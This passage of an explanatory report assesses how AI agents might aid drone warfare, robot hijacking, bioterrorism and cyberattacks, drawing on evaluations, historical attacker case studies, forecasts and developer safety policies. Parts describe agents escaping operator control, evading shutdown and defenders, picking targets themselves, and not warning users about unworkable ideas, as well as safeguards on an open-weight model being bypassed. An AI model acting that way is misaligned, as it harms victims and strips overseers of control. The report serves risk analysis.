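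Newer models may do better. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models could fly a drone to an object and declare that they had arrived. The object was sometimes out of sight at first and sometimes moving. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest score in simulation, 64.4%. The task is simpler than many of the missions in the other study, so comparing the two scores doesn't directly measure progress.

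### One commander and several copies

A first-person-view drone normally needs a pilot for the whole flight, so the number of pilots limits how many drones an army can fly at once. If an AI could fly the drones, an operator could run one copy of it for each drone and another to divide the work among the copies. Park and colleagues tested a nearly identical arrangement with four simulated drones.

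The tasks required the drones to split up. In the hardest, they had to read numbers on three signs, add them and go to the place marked with the total. Sometimes one model controlled all four drones. At other times it acted as a commander, sending written orders to four copies of Gemini Robotics-ER 2 that each flew one drone. The table shows how often some of the models succeeded in each role. The first two columns cover 30 runs each, and the last covers the ten runs of the hardest task.

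| Model | Flying all four drones | Commanding four copies | Commanding, hardest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 50.0% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.7% | 86.7% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 53.3% | 76.7% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 13.3% | 60.0% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.7% | 53.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 3.3% | 50.0% | 10% |

Part of the improvement was unrelated to command. When a weak model became the commander, a better model took over the flying, which is probably why the tiny Qwen3.5-2B improved so much. Gemini Robotics-ER 2 gives a fairer test, because the same model filled every role. It succeeded in 16 of 30 runs when one copy flew all four drones and in 23 when five copies shared the work. Speed explains much of the gain for the leading models. A model that flew all four drones took about 7 seconds to choose each round of moves, so the group moved about eight times a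 minute. With a copy for each drone, the group moved 29 times a minute.

In tests with real aircraft, Gemini 3.7 Flash successfully commanded two drones in five of six attempts at the hardest task, and Claude Opus 5 did so in three. The researchers used only two drones because the radio links of larger groups interfered with one another.

Ordinary planning software may matter as much as the choice of model. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026), a model called GLM with a planning tool brought every drone to its assigned position and landed it safely in all its trials. Grok succeeded in 70% of trials with the tool and none without it, even though the trials without it had a lower standard for success.

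Narrow guidance software has already reduced what an army would gain from AI pilots, because it has made human pilots much easier to find. According to CSIS, soldiers can learn to use a drone's autonomous features in between 30 minutes and a day. A general agent would mainly add the ability to fly many drones with few people and to plan the drones' missions.

### Project Fetch

Anthropic has tested whether AI helps people operate an unfamiliar machine and whether it can operate one alone. *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an August 2025 test in which Anthropic randomly split eight employees who were not robotics experts into two teams of four. Each team had a day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with a program the team wrote, and finally with the robot acting on its own. One team could use Claude, and the other had only the internet.

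The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the programming tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the other team took 361. Claude helped most with connecting a computer to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude believed incorrect information online, gave up on the easiest connection method and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. The gap might have been larger without that hint. But the team without Claude was faster at writing a program to steer the robot and at tracking the robot's position. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself.

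Some of the failures show how much small mistakes matter in physical work. The team with Claude told its robot to walk at a metre a second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot. The same team trained its software to look for a green ball, which the robot then had trouble finding on green artificial grass. The times are a rough guide at best because there were only two teams. The volunteers also used Claude every day at work, so working without it may have slowed the second team more than it would slow most people.

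Ten months later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in a follow-up also called *Project Fetch*, gave the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. Claude took an average of 9 minutes and 35 seconds to complete the four tasks that both human teams had finished, almost 19 times as fast as the people with Claude and 38 times as fast as those without. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved commands. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks by itself, so within a year Claude had gone from helping people with them to doing them almost autonomously.

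Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball. It moved the robot into position behind the ball but had too little control and knocked the ball away, whereas people using the manufacturer's controller had learned to nudge it back. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball, and Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably do the same with more time and better tools. The experiment used an existing robot that could already walk, so it did not test whether a model could design a machine or teach one to move.

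### What copies cannot supply

AI agents can be copied, but drones still have to be built, transported and prepared for launch. At 300 long-range drones a day, Ukraine would use about 110,000 a year, and at 1,000 a day, 365,000. If defenders shoot down 55% of an attacker's drones, the attacker must send about 2.2 for each one that gets through. Numbers this large apply to states with factories and foreign suppliers. Smaller groups that have flown drones, such as the Islamic State, had far fewer.

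Fuel or battery capacity also limits how far a drone can go, whoever is flying it. The tests of general models provide little evidence about range because they cover such short distances. Half of the routes in the study by Navaratnarajah and colleagues were 93 metres or less.

Jamming is a bigger problem for a general agent than for guidance software, because the best commanders are large models that run in data centres and need a radio link to the drones. Models small enough to run on or near the aircraft are improving but are still much weaker. Ramos Silva and Burke tried three small open-weight models on a laptop, and none completed more than two of eight missions. Park and colleagues trained a very small model for flying. On a real drone it succeeded in 11 of 20 flights, compared with nine for Gemini 3.7 Flash and six for Claude Opus 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.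 But as a commander in simulation it succeeded in only one of 30 runs.

Response time limits an agent even when its connection is perfect. In the simulated flights, Gemini 3.7 Flash took about 3.5 seconds to choose each action, while an autopilot corrects the aircraft's position hundreds of times a second. A drone travelling at 15 metres a second would cover more than 50 metres in 3.5 seconds. In real flights, where the video and command links added delay, Gemini failed in all ten attempts to reach a moving target. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that no task with a deadline should depend on the language model.

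A human-level agent would therefore probably direct drones through narrow software instead of flying them itself. This arrangement suits planning, searching and dividing up work, where a delay of a few seconds rarely matters. It also makes the agent depend on whoever can supply reliable aircraft and autopilots.

### Robots that are already in place

The main concern of *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), is that an attacker could take over other people's machines instead of buying any. Vermeer and colleagues expect cars, drones, household robots and other machines that can act without a driver or pilot to become more numerous. These machines are also computers, and many may share the same flaw. If AI becomes able to do any intellectual task that a person can, an attacker could exploit such a flaw to give malicious instructions to large numbers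 of robots, possibly millions through a software update, and the robots would carry them out intelligently.

The paper distinguishes threats by who is behind them. An individual might use a hijacked machine to stalk someone or, at worst, to cause one mass-casualty event. An organised group might cause several. The paper attributes the worst outcomes, comparable to general warfare, only to states and to AI systems that have escaped human control. It excludes robots that a country builds and uses openly in war.

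They propose designing robots for safety from the start, favouring specialised machines over general ones, requiring minimum levels of security and banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities. A robot that can only vacuum floors is of little use to an attacker. But versatility also makes robots commercially valuable, and the authors found few, if any, comprehensive restrictions that would have no economic cost. They also worry that the United States could come to depend on Chinese manufacturers.

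The paper argues from scenarios and acknowledges that experts disagree about when AI this capable might arrive. Later evidence supports some steps of the argument better than others. AI agents have broken into real companies' networks, and Opus 4.7 connected to an unfamiliar robot within minutes, though it had permission and used a cable. There is much less evidence that an agent could control many different machines well once it had access to them. A model that cannot use a robot to push a beach ball to its destination would struggle to do precise work with someone else's robot.

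### Talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. A UN definition describes these as weapons that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. By that definition, a drone is fully autonomous if it finds and attacks a target by itself, but not if it follows a target that a person chose.

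The convention's review conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Decisions require consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. The United States preferred voluntary rules, while Russia argued that the laws of war already apply. Most participating governments replied that those laws were not written with automated targeting in mind. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states as supporting binding rules, but JURIST notes that the count includes states that are only open to negotiating them.

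The conference instead asked a group of government experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the meeting called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. Three days earlier, its *Autonomous weapons* (2026) had urged states to act at once.

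A binding treaty would restrict armies and might limit what manufacturers sell. It would have less effect on a group that already ignores the law, or on a general-purpose AI agent directing civilian drones. In the meantime, the United States and Britain both require "appropriate" human oversight of autonomous weapons, according to Lee, but that word leaves commanders a good deal of discretion.

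## Comparison with the most dangerous human groups

A group that already breaks the law can ignore a treaty, but it still faces other obstacles. Some of the most dangerous groups had plenty of money and recruits but did much less harm than they intended. An agent that anyone can copy would make their successors far more dangerous if these groups lacked skilled workers, but it would help less if they struggled with materials, secrecy or quarrels among members.

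### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious cult that tried to make biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s. It had about 10,000 followers in Japan and more in Russia, and estimates of its wealth run from hundreds of millions of dollars to about a billion. It owned land and laboratories and recruited scientists. Its chief biologist had been a graduate student at Kyoto University, and its chief chemist had a master's degree in organic chemistry.

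The cult's biological programme failed. In 1990 and 1993, it released what it believed to be dangerous organisms or toxins in and around Tokyo, but the material was harmless or nearly harmless and caused no known deaths. According to histories of the cult, its leader promoted loyal followers over able ones, and the small, secretive team knew little about the practical side of the work and could not consult anyone who did.

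The chemical programme did better but fell far short of its aims. The cult planned to make tens of tonnes of the nerve agent sarin in a plant that never worked as intended. Its attacks with much smaller amounts killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and at least 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, and injured thousands. After a newspaper reported on 1 January 1995 that police had found chemical traces near the cult's compound, the cult destroyed most of its stock. It made the subway batch in a hurry because it expected a police raid.

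Aum Shinrikyo was not limited by a lack of money. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's thesis from Tsinghua University, estimates that the cult's sarin programme cost about $69 million in 2026 dollars and the attacks of 11 September 2001 about $900,000. The cult therefore spent about 77 times as much as the September 11 attackers, but its sarin killed fewer than 1% as many people.

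The Aum case, which sceptics often cite as proof that biological weapons are too hard for terrorists, also supports the worry that AI could help such groups succeed. The cult had money, buildings, years of time and a wish to kill, but it lacked good practical knowledge, some of which a human-level agent could supply. Zhang notes that Ouagrham-Gormley calls people like the cult's scientists "sub-experts" because they have advanced theoretical knowledge but no practical experience with weapons. The planning trials suggested that people with some expertise gain most from AI, so AI may help groups like Aum most.

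An agent would not have fixed the cult's other weaknesses. It could not have made the leader listen to bad news, and it might not have reported bad news in the first place. In one of Anthropic's trials, the model developed unworkable ideas in detail without warning the participants.

### The Islamic State's drones

The Islamic State, a jihadist group that seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014, bought small commercial drones through front companies and adapted them in its own workshops. It used them to film battles, guide suicide car bombs and drop small explosives. In October 2016, one of its drones killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq, and the group announced a dedicated drone unit a few months later. General Raymond Thomas, then the head of US special operations, said that about 70 drones flew within 24 hours during the battle for Mosul and nearly halted the Iraqi advance.

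Islamic State's drones killed and wounded people and slowed an army, but no single attack caused mass casualties. Each aircraft carried little and could not fly far. In 2017 the group lost Mosul and Raqqa, along with its workshops and supply routes there, while its opponents brought in more jamming equipment. Its drone attacks then fell sharply.

A lack of pilots does not seem to have been the group's main problem, since beginners could learn to fly its consumer drones. AI agents might have let it fly more drones at once and plan its attacks better, but they could not have replaced its workshops or territory. Its 70 flights on an exceptional day were less than a quarter of the number of long-range drones Ukraine was launching every day in 2026.

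### Ransomware gangs

Conti, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang, depended heavily on skilled labour. Early in 2022 someone leaked years of its internal messages, which showed that it ran as a business with roughly 60 to 100 paid staff, managers, a recruitment department and monthly salaries. Turnover was high, and some recruits did not know they were working for criminals. The US State Department estimated that by January 2022 the gang had more than 1,000 victims and had collected over $150 million in ransom.

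Conti's support for the Russian government led to its collapse. The gang declared that support when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The leak of its internal chats followed within days, and victims became more reluctant to pay because they feared breaking sanctions. The gang shut down a few months later, though many of its members moved to other groups.

Gangs like Conti have caused severe harm without setting out to. In May 2021, Conti disrupted Ireland's public health service for months, even though it handed over the decryption key without payment. The same month, a gang called DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, a company that carries much of the fuel used on the US east coast. The pipeline stopped for several days, and DarkSide announced that it wanted to make money, not cause trouble for society. The gang soon shut down, and US authorities recovered about half of the $4.4 million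 ransom. Causing too much damage hurt the gang's business by making it a target for the US government.

### State units and NotPetya

States can give their hackers more staff, more time and protection from arrest, but they do not always control the results. In June 2017, a unit of Russian military intelligence attacked Ukraine with NotPetya, malware that spread by itself and destroyed data. It soon reached companies in other countries, including the shipping firm Maersk, the drug maker Merck and even the Russian oil company Rosneft. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion.

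Another Russian service showed much more restraint in a campaign that came to light in December 2020. It hid malicious code in an update from the American software company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 organisations installed the update. The spies then broke into only about 100 companies and nine US government agencies, and keeping the number small helped them stay hidden. The operation ran for 9 to 15 months. Microsoft's president guessed that more than 1,000 engineers had worked on it.

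NotPetya could not check whether a computer belonged to an intended victim. An AI agent could, so a careful operator might use agents to cause less unintended damage. But NotPetya's developers knew in advance what their program could do, while an agent can find a way past obstacles that would stop ordinary malware. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without anyone having chosen it as a target.

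### What agents would change

These groups ran into six kinds of limit. The table gives a judgement of what would happen to each limit if the group had a human-level agent and could run many copies of it.

| Limit | Cyberattacks | Biology | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled people | Eases greatly | Eases desk work; laboratory skill much less | Eases planning and programming; crews still needed |
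| Time | Eases greatly, except for waiting | Eases planning; experiments take as long | Eases planning; building and transport take as long |
| Money | Eases | Little change | Little change |
| Materials and equipment | Few needed | Little change | Little change |
| Secrecy | Better in some ways, worse in others | Slightly better, as fewer people know | Slightly better before an attack, unchanged during it |
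| Cohesion and motive | Fewer quarrels; control of agents becomes a problem | Fewer recruits needed; motive unchanged | Fewer recruits needed; motive unchanged |

Hacking groups would gain most from extra skilled labour. Conti employed dozens of people to do work that agents can increasingly do. The best models can now get through a simulated network with strong controls but no defenders. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but that privately run agents could help with many tasks at once. Conti's separate departments for different jobs fit that argument.

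In biology, AI has so far helped beginners much more with written questions than with laboratory work. For drones, agents would mainly help a group write software and coordinate many aircraft.

The same pattern holds for speed. Human intruders typically take about three days to get from first access to stealing data, while suspected ShinyHunters affiliates using agents stole data from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Physical projects have slower steps. Zhang cites 272 US terrorism cases with usable dates, a quarter of which took more than 285 days to prepare. Agents could shorten the planning, giving police less time to notice it, but they could not make organisms grow or parcels arrive faster.

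Cheap labour saves the most money in cyberattacks, where labour is the main expense. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. A biological programme would still have to pay for a laboratory, and a drone programme for aircraft. An agent could compare prices and write to suppliers, but a supplier that checks its customers can still refuse the order.

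The effect on secrecy is harder to judge. If each member of a plot has a 10% chance of reporting it, a group of 20 has a 12% chance of keeping its secret, while a group of three has a 73% chance. Agents could therefore help plotters avoid exposure by reducing the number of people they need. But unless the plotters run an open-weight model themselves, the model's provider may notice the plot, as Anthropic did with the espionage campaign of 2025.

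Hacking agents can also be easy to detect, which matters most to spies, who need to stay hidden for months, and less to thieves. The median time to detection was 14 days among the intrusions that the security company Mandiant investigated in 2025, according to Zhang's thesis. Agents that can copy everything valuable in a day and a half don't need to stay hidden that long.

Copies of an agent would not have split over the invasion of Ukraine or asked for higher wages. But they can still refuse an order, copy one another's mistakes or pursue something their operator did not ask for, so a leader who replaced staff with agents would find them hard to control in different ways. Unless the operator loses control, the motive for an attack must still come from a person, because an agent that follows instructions has none of its own.

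### Scales for ranking attackers

Comparing AI agents with the most dangerous human groups requires a way to rank those groups. The best-known ranking comes from a 2024 RAND study of how AI companies could protect their model weights from theft. It divides cyber operations into five levels of operational capacity.

| Level | Typical attacker | People, up to | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | 1 | $1,000 |
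| 2 | Professional working opportunistically | 1 | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | 10 | $1 million |
| 4 | Capable state, standard operation | 100 | $10 million |
| 5 | Most capable states, top priority | 1,000 | $1 billion |

The levels describe a single operation, not a whole organisation, so Conti belongs at level 3 even though it employed far more than ten people.

Two of these measures are less useful for agents, because agents can be copied. Ten people working for three months put in about 5,200 hours. At the price projected earlier for agents' programming work in late 2026, that would cost roughly $400 to $4,000, which is within the budget of a level 2 attacker. A thousand people working for a year put in 2 million hours, which would cost about $150,000 to $1.5 million, or around the budget of a criminal syndicate. These estimates assume that agents could do all the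 work, which they can't yet. States also have human spies, secret stocks of software flaws and the ability to intercept other people's communications, so a gang with 1,000 agents would have as large a workforce as a level 5 attacker but might still be less capable.

Zhang's taxonomy covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as hacking. It rates an attacker separately on six attributes:

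- technical sophistication in using AI, from typing requests to changing a model's weights
- prior knowledge of the field, from none to mastery
- organisational capacity, from one person or a tiny cluster to an institution with 100 or more members
- infrastructure, from public resources to large dedicated facilities
- money, from under $1,000 to over $10 million
- time, from under a day to more than six months

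Infrastructure has four tiers and the other attributes have five each, which makes 12,500 possible profiles. Separate ratings are useful because real groups are strong in some attributes and weak in others. Aum would be in the top tier for organisation, money and time, but clearly lower for practical knowledge. An overall label such as "well-resourced" would hide that weakness, which ruined its biological programme.

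AI developers often describe attackers much more vaguely. Zhang reviewed the safety policies of 12 developers and found at least three that did not describe an attacker. Amazon's policy refers to someone who is not an expert in the subject. The start-up Magic is more precise and imagines a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million to spend on computing. Two companies that imagine different attackers can test the same model and reach different conclusions about its danger without noticing why.

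The taxonomy is new, and its tiers are not easy to apply. One of Zhang's worked examples is a radicalised researcher who has used little more than consumer chatbots, yet Zhang gives this person a rating meant for someone who can run and control their own models. Zhang also acknowledges that the top tier for money rests on very few cases. Finally, the taxonomy treats people, knowledge and skill with AI as separate, but a good enough agent could provide an attacker with all three at once.

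### A forecast for autonomous hacking agents

A March 2026 study defined a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent as one that could plan and carry out attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without human supervision, performing at level 3 or higher on RAND's scale. The study describes level 3 as the level of "sophisticated criminal groups and possibly even intelligence agencies". Besides hacking, the agent would need to set up its own servers, obtain money and computing power, coordinate its copies, avoid shutdown and adapt when defenders responded.

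The study covers these agents first as tools for states and criminals, then as possible threat actors in their own right. Operators might lose control of an agent because it pursued the wrong goal, an enemy took it over, or many agents interacted in unforeseen ways. According to the study, this is unlikely with early versions, which would struggle to sustain themselves while people tried to shut them down.

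To estimate when such agents might arrive, the study projected when agents would succeed half the time at one-month tasks, counted as about 192 hours of skilled human work. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had a time horizon of 6 hours and 34 minutes on software tasks. Reaching 192 hours takes 4.9 more doublings, which at seven months each gives late 2028. For hacking, the study used a time horizon of 1 hour and 20 minutes in about mid-2025 and a doubling time of eight months, which gives the second quarter of 2030. The study describes the 2028 to 2030 range as a naive extrapolation.

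Both doubling times are now out of date. AISI's newer figure for hacking is 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than even that trend predicted. Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 on 291 hacking tasks (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*). For software, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November update put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. The table applies the study's method to these figures.

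| Starting point | Horizon | Doubling time | Reaches 192 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, mid-2025 (March study) | 1.3 hours | 8 months | Second quarter of 2030 |
| Software, GPT-5.2 (March study) | 6.6 hours | 7 months | Late 2028 |
| Hacking, mid-2025, newer AISI rate | 1.3 hours | 4.7 months | Spring 2028 |
| Hacking, GPT-5.3 Codex (Lyptus) | 3.1 hours | 5.7 months | End of 2028 |
| The same model with five times the tokens | 10.5 hours | 5.7 months | Early 2028 |
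| Software, GPT-6 Astra (METR) | 40 hours | 3.6 months | Spring 2027 |

The same naive method therefore now points to a date between 2027 and 2028. The starting horizons are less certain than the rates of growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that different assumptions changed its doubling times by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in the human working times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. For GPT-6 Astra, an error of up to that size could put the date anywhere from about January to October 2027. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn, in the full title of METR's own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

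A month-long horizon at 50% success may not be enough, because an attacker gets only one chance at some steps of a campaign. METR measured GPT-5.2's horizon at more than six hours for 50% success, but only 55 minutes for 80%. If a campaign needed a six-month horizon, the study's dates would move to between 2030 and early 2032. At the newest rate for software, the same change would add only about nine months.

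The study points out that such an agent becomes possible only when its slowest-improving ability is good enough. That ability may well be evasion, which improved little between OpenAI's last two generations of models. Faisal reports that METR's update found models still fall short of people on work that requires judgement. Both are good reasons to expect that an agent able to run a long, stealthy campaign alone will arrive later than the extrapolation for software implies.

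Some of the danger doesn't depend on full autonomy, as the thefts by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates show. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not meet the study's definition, because they did not have to pay for their own servers or stay hidden for months. But they got past a real company's defences about four months after the study came out.

### How soon other groups could follow

The first agents of this kind would probably belong to a few large companies and the states able to build or steal them. Other groups could get them later, when a developer publishes the weights of a comparable model. Lee and Barry (2026) estimated this delay for Epoch AI in October, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. They found that the best open-weight model at hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models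 had six to seven months earlier.

Other estimates of the delay are similar or a little shorter. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the earlier GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months before it on short tasks and almost seven months before it on cyber ranges. *CAISI's Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged the model's hacking ability close to that of a closed model released four months earlier. Lyptus Research found an average delay of 5.7 months.

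Open-weight models seem to lag in general ability as well as in hacking. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model 93 days behind on general ability in December, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average delay of four months for the first part of the year. Both delays are shorter than Lee and Barry's figure for hacking. However, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind on general ability and only four on hacking. The choice of tests and models probably explains much of this variation.

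If the delay stays at four to seven months, a capability that closed models reach in spring 2027 would be free to download by the end of that year, and one they reach at the end of 2028 would be available by mid-2029. Keeping a closed model from the public would therefore delay criminals but not stop them. Uren (2026) made this argument in June in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. A developer might choose not to publish a model this dangerous, or governments might block its publication, but GLM-5.3's release is not encouraging.

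Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of attempts in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and liken the model's ability to build attacks to that of Claude Mythos Preview. Lee and Barry's estimate suggests that GLM-5.3 was probably closer to the models just before Mythos Preview. Irregular's results also point to real but unreliable ability. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks and completed three of them at least once. Irregular had not seen an open-weight model do better. In a separate test of finding planted flaws, code that the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that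 Irregular examined, so that test is weaker evidence of how well it would find flaws in unfamiliar software.

Such a model is cheap to run. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for comparable closed models. AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the range, though neither open-weight model finished it.

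It is not yet clear how much harm has followed. So many serious software flaws became public in October 2026 that people began calling the month "Black October". In response, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his earlier views in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but his best guess was that more people were now working to find and repair flaws. Disclosures can rise because defenders are searching harder, so they are weak evidence that attacks have increased.

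### How many groups want mass harm

Even if many groups could soon get such agents, few seem to want mass harm, and past cases support this objection well. DarkSide and Conti wanted money, states usually fear retaliation, and most terrorists choose technically simple methods. Zhang cites a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000.

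Violent groups may have avoided ambitious methods partly because they lacked the skill, and agents could change that. Suppose 200 groups want to cause mass casualties and 1% of them, or two groups, are able to. If agents raised that share to 10%, 20 groups would be able to, even if the number that wanted to stayed the same. Nobody knows the true numbers, and the people most determined to cause mass harm may be bad at using AI or at organising anything. Aum Shinrikyo shows that a rich group with trained scientists can have such aims, but it is famous partly because it was unusual.

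The objection is strongest for bioterrorism. An infectious disease could kill the attackers' own supporters, and it is of little use to anyone who wants money or territory. The objection is weaker for drones, which suit the limited aims of many armed groups. The Islamic State used its drones to win battles, and a similar group would have ordinary military reasons to want more of them.

The comparison is weakest for cyberattacks, because a criminal who only wants money can still shut down a hospital or a fuel pipeline. Fear of the police made some gangs more careful after 2021, but that caution depends on people who have something to lose and who decide on each target. A gang that let hundreds of agents choose targets might not learn that it had attacked a hospital until the damage was done.

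## Expert judgement, official warnings and forecasts

Experiments cannot show how many gangs would let AI agents choose their targets, or how many groups would attempt a biological attack if an AI could guide them. Developers therefore rely on expert judgement when they decide whether to release a model, and governments rely on it when they decide what to prepare for. This judgement appears in company policies, official warnings and numerical forecasts.

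### How developers define a dangerous level of ability

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies of 12 developers as they stood in December 2025. Nine of the policies contain capability thresholds. OpenAI's policy has two levels. A "High" model would significantly increase an existing danger and needs safeguards before release. A "Critical" model would create a new kind of danger and also needs safeguards during development.

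A threshold usually describes who the user is and what the model would help that person do. It also needs a baseline for comparison. OpenAI compares a model's help with biology to the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for its higher biology threshold. Fixing the baseline in the past prevents a developer from arguing that its model adds no danger because a competitor already sells an equally capable one.

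The table paraphrases the thresholds of four leading developers. For biology it gives the lower level, which also covers chemical weapons.

| Developer and version | Hacking | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No threshold | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits valuable flaws automatically | Gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat |
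| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps groups with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta, 2025 | Breaks into a well-protected company network from start to finish | Lets small groups of low or moderate skill carry out complex laboratory work reliably |

Meta has since issued a second version of its policy, which Zhang cites. Different evidence would be needed to show whether a model meets each biology threshold, although the thresholds sound alike. Active Site's laboratory trial is directly relevant to Meta's wording. The other three thresholds are less clear about whether good written advice would be enough to meet them.

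Anthropic is the exception on hacking, because its current policy has no threshold for it. Its 2025 policy had a provisional category for cyber operations, under which it might have limited access to a model or released it in stages, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). Anthropic's strongest models do have safeguards against harmful hacking, but outsiders cannot tell from the current policy what level of ability would lead the company to strengthen them.

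Few policies set a threshold for self-replication. Magic includes it among its main threats, while Microsoft and xAI cover the broader topics of autonomy and loss of control. OpenAI treats it as a research topic, and Anthropic's 2025 policy listed it as a capability that might later need a threshold. Anthropic now has a threshold for AI systems that could sabotage important work from a trusted position, such as inside an AI company, but this is a different danger from a model that spreads across other people's servers. The chain of copies that Air and colleagues produced would not by itself have crossed a threshold at any of the four developers in the table.

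None of the 12 policies lists drones or other conventional weapons among its main threats. A 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense argues that developers should give conventional attacks about as much weight as chemical and biological ones, and should hire terrorism experts to assess them. Developers have a reason to leave these attacks out, because their policies are about catastrophes and a conventional attack seldom kills as many people as an epidemic could. But most terrorists use conventional weapons, so AI could help with many attacks without reaching any threshold in the policies.

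### What the policies commit companies to

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

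Anthropic argues that the total danger depends on every developer. It says that if one paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. This is a real problem, but any developer can use the same argument to justify continuing. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that standards could weaken across the industry if companies measure risk relative to their competitors.

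Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies handle risk, scored the 12 policies on 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices in the group would have scored 54%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Their policies tend to use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how likely or how large a harm would have to be.

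The scores measure written commitments, so a company's score may not reflect how carefully it acts. Low scores are also less surprising here than they would be in aviation, because the AI industry began writing these policies in 2023. Anthropic's 34% was for a policy it has since replaced.

### Recent decisions about biology

Anthropic treats a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company can show that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic first added its stronger safeguards under this rule in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI made similar precautionary decisions for biology with ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and for hacking with GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower biology threshold.

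Such a decision means that the developer can no longer rule out the danger. It is much weaker evidence that an undergraduate could make a weapon using the model. Adding safeguards on this basis makes sense for a company, because unnecessary safeguards do far less harm than a catastrophe. But people are wrong to cite these precautionary decisions as proof of what models can do.

Anthropic's higher threshold is much harder to meet. The model would have to replace the scarce expertise that now prevents most groups from developing new weapons. A well-funded team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, could then do without one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. The model would have to help from design through deployment, and the weapon would have to be capable of consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.

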